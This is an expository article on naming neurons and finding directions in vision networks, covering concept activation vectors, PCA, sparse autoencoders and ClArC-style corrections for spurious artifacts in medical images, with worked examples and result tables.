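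With 1,000 names, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.023, so the chosen name's accuracy is within 0.046 of the best name's. However, accuracy is a poor score here. If a neuron is active on 5% of the images, a concept that appears in no image agrees with it on 95% of them.

For AUC, the guarantee also depends on how common the concept is: $r$ grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the share of images that contain the concept. The value of $2r$ is about 0.15 for a concept in 10% of the images, but about 1.5 for an artifact in 0.1% of them. The larger value guarantees nothing, because AUC only ranges from 0 to 1. In simulations with a concept this rare, estimates of AUC were much less reliable than those of IoU.

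Yan and colleagues measured stability with a bootstrap. They drew a new collection of the same size from the original images, allowing repeats, and labelled the neuron again. They did this 100 times. The table shows how often the most common name came up, averaged over neurons.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 67% | 79% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 51% | 91% |
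| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 54% | 28% |

A single Network Dissection label for a neuron in the ConvNeXt is therefore not very reliable. It took about seven names to cover 90% of the runs. Yan and colleagues suggest reporting such a set of names instead of one, and give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right name. For this bound, they assume that the right name is on the list of candidates and that its true score is higher than every other name's by a known margin.

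### A stable label for the wrong feature

Yan and colleagues begin their paper with a hypothetical neuron that is labeled as detecting lung opacity in chest X-rays but actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. We can check which tests would expose this error by working through the case with invented numbers.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 X-rays have the marking, and the neuron is active on exactly those. Lung opacity appears in 520 X-rays, and 450 of these have the marking. The label "lung opacity" then has a precision of 87%, a recall of 90% and an IoU of 0.79. If nobody has recorded the markings, "lung opacity" may well be the best label available.

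| Test | Would it expose the wrong label? |
|---|---|
| People check the most activating X-rays | Probably not, because 90% of them show opacity |
| IoU on the same X-rays | No, because 0.79 looks good |
| Bootstrap | No, because each new collection has nearly the same correlation |
| IoU on X-rays from another hospital | Yes, if the marking is absent there |
| Generated images (CoSy) | Yes, if the generated X-rays show opacity without the marking |
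| Edited images (MAIA) | Yes, if the agent erases the marking or adds it to another X-ray |

The tests that work all separate the opacity from the marking. More X-rays from the same source would only make the wrong label more stable. CoSy's scores fail a sanity check, but that weakness concerns labels that are too narrow, whereas "lung opacity" is the wrong concept altogether. CoSy could therefore still expose the mistake, because the neuron stays inactive when the opacity appears without the marking, and the AUC falls to about 0.5.

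Generated images may be unreliable for medical data, because a general image generator may draw unrealistic X-rays and one trained on the hospital's own data could reproduce the marking along with the opacity. Editing real X-rays avoids some of these problems, since only the edited part changes.

Edits would also suit the brightened X-rays, where a crop or a heatmap is little help. Darkening an X-ray that strongly activates the neuron and measuring the activation again takes one line of code. But the agent's instructions mention recolouring and removing colour, not changing the brightness, and removing the colour from a grey X-ray would not change it.

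## Using directions and sparse features in place of neurons

An analyst who already has some brightened X-rays and some normal ones can compute a direction that separates the two kinds of image. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, so the analyst doesn't need to find a brightness neuron. This avoids most of the problems with example images, although directions have other problems.

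### Computing a direction from marked images

A concept activation vector (CAV) starts from images that somebody has marked as containing a concept or lacking it. The network turns each image into a list $a$ with one activation per neuron. A linear classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM), then looks for weights $h$ and an offset $b$ that separate the two groups. With $t = 1$ for images that contain the concept and $t = -1$ for the others, it minimises

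$$\frac{1}{n} \sum \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t\,(h^\top a + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert h \rVert .$$

The first term penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second keeps the weights small. The weights $h$ are the CAV, and a new image's score is $h^\top a$.

The classifier's only goal is to separate the groups, so its weights can point away from the concept. *Navigating Neural Space*, a 2022 paper on this problem, blames "distractor directions", which are signals unrelated to the concept that the classifier uses to improve the separation. Suppose neuron A responds to rulers and to bright light, and neuron B responds only to bright light:

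| Photograph | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, no ruler | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dim, ruler | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bright, no ruler | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bright, ruler | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Adding a ruler raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, so the ruler's direction is (1, 0). But an SVM would assign weights proportional to (1, −1), because A − B separates the photographs perfectly. B gets a large weight only because subtracting it cancels out the light. Anyone who read the weights as a list of ruler neurons would wrongly include B.

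The pattern-based CAV replaces the classifier with a covariance. With $t$ now equal to 1 or 0, it is

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} .$$

For yes-or-no marks, the pattern equals the average activations of the images with the concept minus the average of those without it. Here that gives the correct direction, (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0). The light cancels because it is equally common in both groups. If most of the ruler photographs were bright, the pattern would point partly towards light. Delzer and Bender therefore say that all the marked images should usually come from one class. If they come from several classes and rulers mostly lie next to melanomas, a "ruler" direction will also point partly towards melanoma.

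The SVM is still the better detector because it ranks both ruler photographs first, while the pattern (1, 0) ranks the bright photograph without a ruler above the dim one with a ruler. Pahde and colleagues recommend finding artifact images with SVMs and correcting a network with patterns.

CAVs also help find artifacts that the original marks missed. An analyst computes a CAV from a few known cases, sorts the unmarked images by score, checks the highest-scoring ones, and recomputes the CAV with the corrected marks. Some of the highest-scoring images marked as artifact-free turned out to contain rulers or pacemakers, and one contained barely visible ink.

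### Where one neuron is enough

Pahde and colleagues compared SVM-based CAVs with the best single neuron for six artifacts. CAVs were better for brightness, as described earlier. The table shows average precision for the other five, using the best layer in each case. They tested four layers of each convolutional network but only the last layer of the vision transformer.

| Artifact | VGG16: CAV | VGG16: neuron | ResNet50: CAV | ResNet50: neuron | Transformer: CAV | Transformer: neuron |
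|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Ruler | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Black circle | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Timestamp | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pacemaker | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

A single neuron does about as well as a CAV for the black circle and the timestamp in the VGG16, and better for the pacemaker in the ResNet50. Timestamps are the only artifact in the table for which a single neuron does reasonably well in all three networks. A single neuron is clearly worse than a CAV for rulers in all three.

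A single neuron can beat a CAV. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG16, the best timestamp neuron reached 0.83 and the CAV only 0.43. The CAV could have matched the neuron by giving it all the weight, but a CAV has hundreds of weights to fit, and some of them probably fit chance features of the marked images that don't recur in new ones.

The single neurons would look much better if measured by AUROC instead of average precision. Band-aids are rare, and the best neuron for them in the fourth layer of the VGG16 has an AUROC of 0.98 but an average precision of 0.44.

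In the third block of the ResNet50, the map of neurons had a large group whose example images showed the black circle's border. But the best single neuron in that block had an average precision of only 0.26, compared with 0.86 for the CAV. An analyst could have named many neurons "black border" without finding one that reliably picks out the affected images.

In the tenth layer of the VGG16, the best pacemaker neuron scored 0.52. The published scores don't include the neuron's number, so it may or may not be #436. The researchers also needed marked images to choose each "best" neuron, so using a neuron didn't save them the work of marking images.

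### A name supplied in advance

A concept activation vector (CAV) for pacemakers is called "pacemaker" because a person labelled images as containing pacemakers. This makes naming easy, but the name describes what the person wanted to find, and the direction may represent something else. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because researchers scrutinise directions found without labels but rarely question those they set out to find.

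They tested how far a CAV can depend on the wrong features, using 148 kinds of object in a ResNet50. For each kind, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that this classifier mistook for images of horses. They trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from other images without horses, so it never saw a horse in training.

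On new images, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy and the ones that had never seen the object averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two directions for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". The researchers conclude that much of the ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object.

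I think that is broadly right, but the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The second classifier learned from the first one's mistakes, so some similarity is built in. The mistakes could also include cows, which share legs and a coat with horses, not just background. The ordinary classifiers had only 100 training images and far more activations than images, so they could separate their training data perfectly in every case. More marked images might give better directions.

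For an artifact, the same failure would produce a "ruler" CAV that partly detects ink marks. High accuracy on images from the same hospital would not reveal this. A heatmap for the CAV might reveal it by highlighting the ink.

### Directions found without marked images

Principal component analysis (PCA) can be used even when nobody knows what the artifact is, because it finds directions without labeled examples. Its first component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones.

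PCA on the four ruler photographs gives (0.75, 0.66), which mostly follows the light, and (0.66, −0.75), which is close to the SVM's direction. The second component separates the ruler photographs from the others, although PCA used no information about rulers. But it accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and it comes with no name, so a person would still have to look at the high- and low-scoring images and work out what they have in common.

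Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) used PCA to search ImageNet for spurious features. As Pahde and colleagues describe it, they kept the top 128 components, ranked them by how confidently the model classified reference images along each direction, and had people decide which were spurious. Their correction, SpuFix, replaces a spurious component's value $\alpha$ with $\min(\alpha, 0)$. A value of 3, which would support the class, becomes 0, while −1 is unchanged. SpuFix requires no retraining or set of marked images, but a person must judge each component.

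A rare artifact can easily fall outside the top components. If it shifts the activations by a distance $s$ in a share $p$ of the images, it contributes $p(1-p)s^2$ to the variance along its direction. For the same shift, a feature present in half the images contributes about 25 times as much as one present in 1%. Pahde and colleagues note more generally that methods of this kind do not guarantee that any direction will represent the artifact.

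### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also needs no marked images, but its directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than neurons. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j f_j .$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j \ge 0$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. A common version minimises

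$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j ,$$

which rewards an accurate copy and penalises total activity. Other versions keep only the highest values of $z_j$ and set the rest to zero.

SAEs are meant to undo superposition. In the layer described earlier, the directions are (1, 0) for rulers, (0, 1) for ink marks and (0.7, 0.7) for hair. Activations of (0.7, 0.7) could come from hair at strength 1, or from a ruler and an ink mark at strength 0.7 each. An SAE is trained to keep total feature activity low, so it would represent them as hair, with a total of 1, rather than as the pair, with a total of 1.4. This is usually right if rulers and ink marks seldom appear together. But when both appear at full strength, hair at strength 1.43 still has a lower total than two features at strength 1, so the SAE could report hair in an image that has none.

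#### Are the features easier to name?

The best evidence on this comes from language models, and it is discouraging. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) examined 200 randomly chosen SAE features from one layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the texts that activated the feature most had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the remaining 45, only 23, or 11.5% of the full sample, had an accurate description on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features.

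Low-numbered features were more likely to have both. Ordinary neurons are numbered arbitrarily, but the researchers say this result fits the SAE's "Matryoshka" structure, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested descriptions on new inputs. They randomly chose features from 36 SAEs for a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and had a language model try to write a rule for which tokens (words or pieces of words) activate each one. It wrote rules for 79% of the features, but only 26% of the features had a rule that passed the test on tokens the language model hadn't seen. A rule passed if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on tokens that activate the feature and on tokens that don't, was at least 0.75.

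This result shows how often a program can produce a description that fails on new data. It doesn't mean that 74% of SAE features are meaningless, because the data were individual tokens from a spelling task, and a feature for legal language, for example, might show no pattern there. The result also isn't direct evidence about images or artifacts.

Even a rule that passes such a test can be misleading. A rule for a feature associated with the letter "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1-score over the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The feature also responded to tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", where the "b" comes later.

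Zhang and colleagues ran one image experiment, with ten ImageNet classes. They measured how well the set of images that activate a feature matches a class. For "tench", a fish, the best single feature in one SAE had an F1-score of 0.45, but requiring five features to be active at once raised it to 0.77. So a concept can be spread over several SAE features, just as it can be spread over neurons. But this depends on the type of SAE. For 12 of the 15 concepts in their image and text data, the best overall match was a single feature in an SAE that keeps only the strongest activations.

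None of these studies compares SAE features with neurons from the same layer under the same test, so they don't show which are easier to name. Pahde and colleagues suggest searching for artifacts with SAEs but leave it to future work.

#### Features that the model does not use

A feature with a good name may also be irrelevant to the model's answer. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network whose main task was to estimate the direction a neutrino came from, using signals from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE on the 256 numbers that summarise each event and found features for properties such as brightness and signal quality. They tested these names on separate data, against matched controls and in SAEs trained from different random starting points. The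 last check matters because the number that identifies a feature is specific to one training run.

The names held up, but removing or overwriting the named features left the estimated direction essentially unchanged. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the estimate by 56° on average, so the summary was essential. The estimate depended mostly on one stable direction that has "no simple physics name", so explaining the network by its well-named features would have missed what drives its answer.

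The same features did matter when the researchers trained a new output to predict how wrong each direction estimate would be. This output relied on the features for bright, clean signals. A feature can therefore matter to one output but not to another that uses the same activations, much as a neuron's relevance depends on the class.

### Correcting a network without naming a neuron

An analyst with marked images can try to remove an artifact's influence without naming the artifact or knowing what any neuron does. For example, they could mark the images in a suspicious SpRAy cluster and compute a CAV from those. But if the cluster reflected a rare sign of disease instead of an artifact, the correction would make the network worse.

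Projective ClArC (P-ClArC), a method from Anders and colleagues, overwrites the part of the activations that lies along the CAV:

$$a' = a - v\,(v^\top a) + v\,(v^\top z) ,$$

where $v$ is the CAV scaled to length 1 and $z$ is the average of the activations on clean images. Every image then has the same score along $v$. In the two-neuron example, $z$ is (1, 1), and the choice of CAV makes a big difference:

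| Photograph | Before | Projecting out (1, 0) | Projecting out (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, no ruler | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dim, ruler | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Bright, no ruler | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Bright, ruler | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |

Removing the pattern direction (1, 0) makes photographs with and without a ruler identical, so later layers can't use the ruler. Removing the SVM's direction leaves them different, and a later neuron that adds A and B could detect the ruler. But removing the pattern direction also leaves neuron A with no information about light. This loss of valid information that shares a direction with the artifact is collateral damage.

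Reactive P-ClArC limits the damage by applying the projection only under certain conditions, for example when the CAV detects the artifact.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) instead trains the network a little further with an extra penalty:

$$\bigl(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot h\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into an answer, and the gradient $\nabla_a f(a)$ measures how the answer changes with each activation. The penalty is large if moving along the CAV $h$ changes the answer. If the answer is $w_A A + w_B B$ and $h$ is (1, 0), the penalty is $w_A^2$. Training pushes the weight on A towards zero but can raise the weight on B, so the network can still use the light. With P-ClArC, the network can't make this adjustment unless someone retrains the later layers.

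#### How well the corrections work

Pahde and colleagues applied these methods to the planted artifacts. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on normal test images, then the accuracy when every test image has the artifact. The uncorrected networks received the same further training without a penalty, so their figures can differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
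|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, black circle | 85% / 25% | 82% / 64% | 42% / 58% | 84% / 59% |
| VGG16, timestamp | 97% / 67% | 96% / 95% | 78% / 88% | 97% / 89% |
| VGG16, brightness | 83% / 53% | 83% / 82% | 77% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
| ResNet50, black circle | 87% / 28% | 86% / 76% | 82% / 59% | 87% / 60% |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 97% / 62% | 97% / 96% | 83% / 92% | 97% / 92% |
| ResNet50, brightness | 81% / 44% | 82% / 79% | 72% / 76% | 81% / 76% |
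| Transformer, black circle | 81% / 27% | 81% / 31% | 81% / 30% | 81% / 30% |
| Transformer, timestamp | 93% / 42% | 93% / 42% | 93% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Transformer, brightness | 80% / 25% | 80% / 31% | 80% / 32% | 80% / 32% |

In the VGG16 trained on brightened X-rays, RR-ClArC almost eliminated the problem, even though nobody could interpret neurons #89 and #143. It also worked better than deletion did in the melanoma network from the SemanticLens study, where removing 40 labelled neurons still left a large drop. However, the two cases used different networks and tests.

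In some cases P-ClArC did serious damage, cutting the VGG16's accuracy on normal skin images from 85% to 42%. The reactive version avoided nearly all of this harm but handled the black circle no better than plain P-ClArC. But P-ClArC worked well on the heart recordings. The share of recordings wrongly assigned to the affected condition fell from 43% to 2%, and overall accuracy on normal recordings stayed at 96%.

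The CAV-based methods hardly helped the vision transformers, even for brightness, where the CAV in the last layer separated brightened and normal X-rays perfectly. A direction can detect an artifact very well without being the only way the artifact affects the model's answer. After RR-ClArC, the transformer's measured sensitivity along the CAV for the black circle fell from 1.47 to 0.00, which would suggest that the correction had worked, but accuracy with the circle rose by only four points.

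Right for the Right Reasons, the older method that the researchers left out of the tests on brightened X-rays, did better on transformers with the other two artifacts. It penalises the network for responding to pixels inside a mask of the artifact. With exact masks, it raised accuracy from 27% to 59% with the black circle and from 42% to 54% with the timestamp.

#### Using only clean images

All of these corrections require somebody to have found the artifact. If an analyst has only a set of images known to be clean, they could scale down the neurons that stay inactive on them. One simple rule multiplies each neuron's activation by

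$$\frac{m}{m + \lambda} ,$$

where $m$ is the neuron's average squared activation on the clean images and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A neuron that responds only to watermarks has $m = 0$, so the rule switches it off even if nobody knows that watermarks are a problem.

The rule fails when an artifact shares a neuron with something common. The hypothetical neuron for grass and watermarks has an $m$ of about 0.067 if a fifth of the clean images contain grass. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the neuron keeps 87% of its activation, so most of its response to watermarks remains. The rule would also suppress a neuron for a rare disease if no clean image showed that disease.

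### An independent comparison

Researchers often test correction methods on data with plenty of images that break the spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender used small datasets with very strong correlations, which they consider more typical of medicine. They compared five methods on synthetic and real images:

- P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.
- Group DRO, which trains the network to do well on whichever group of images it currently handles worst. A group is a combination of class and confounder, such as "benign with ruler".
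- Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which generates edited versions of images that change the network's answer and adds them to the training data.

Methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved the networks most consistently. It was also the only method that didn't require labels showing which group each image belonged to. But its edited images are useful only if they are labeled with the right class. If an edit removes a ruler and the network's answer changes from "melanoma" to "benign", someone or something has to establish that the lesion is still a melanoma.

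Group information was a major obstacle for the other four methods. Delzer and Bender ran each method once with the true groups and once with groups derived from SpRAy, which performed poorly on these datasets.

Choosing the settings was unreliable too. RR-ClArC needs a weight for its penalty, and the values that Pahde and colleagues selected ranged from 10 to 5 trillion, depending on the network and dataset. Researchers normally choose this weight by testing several values on validation images. If only two of those images show a benign lesion with a ruler, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image classified correctly by chance can decide which setting looks best.
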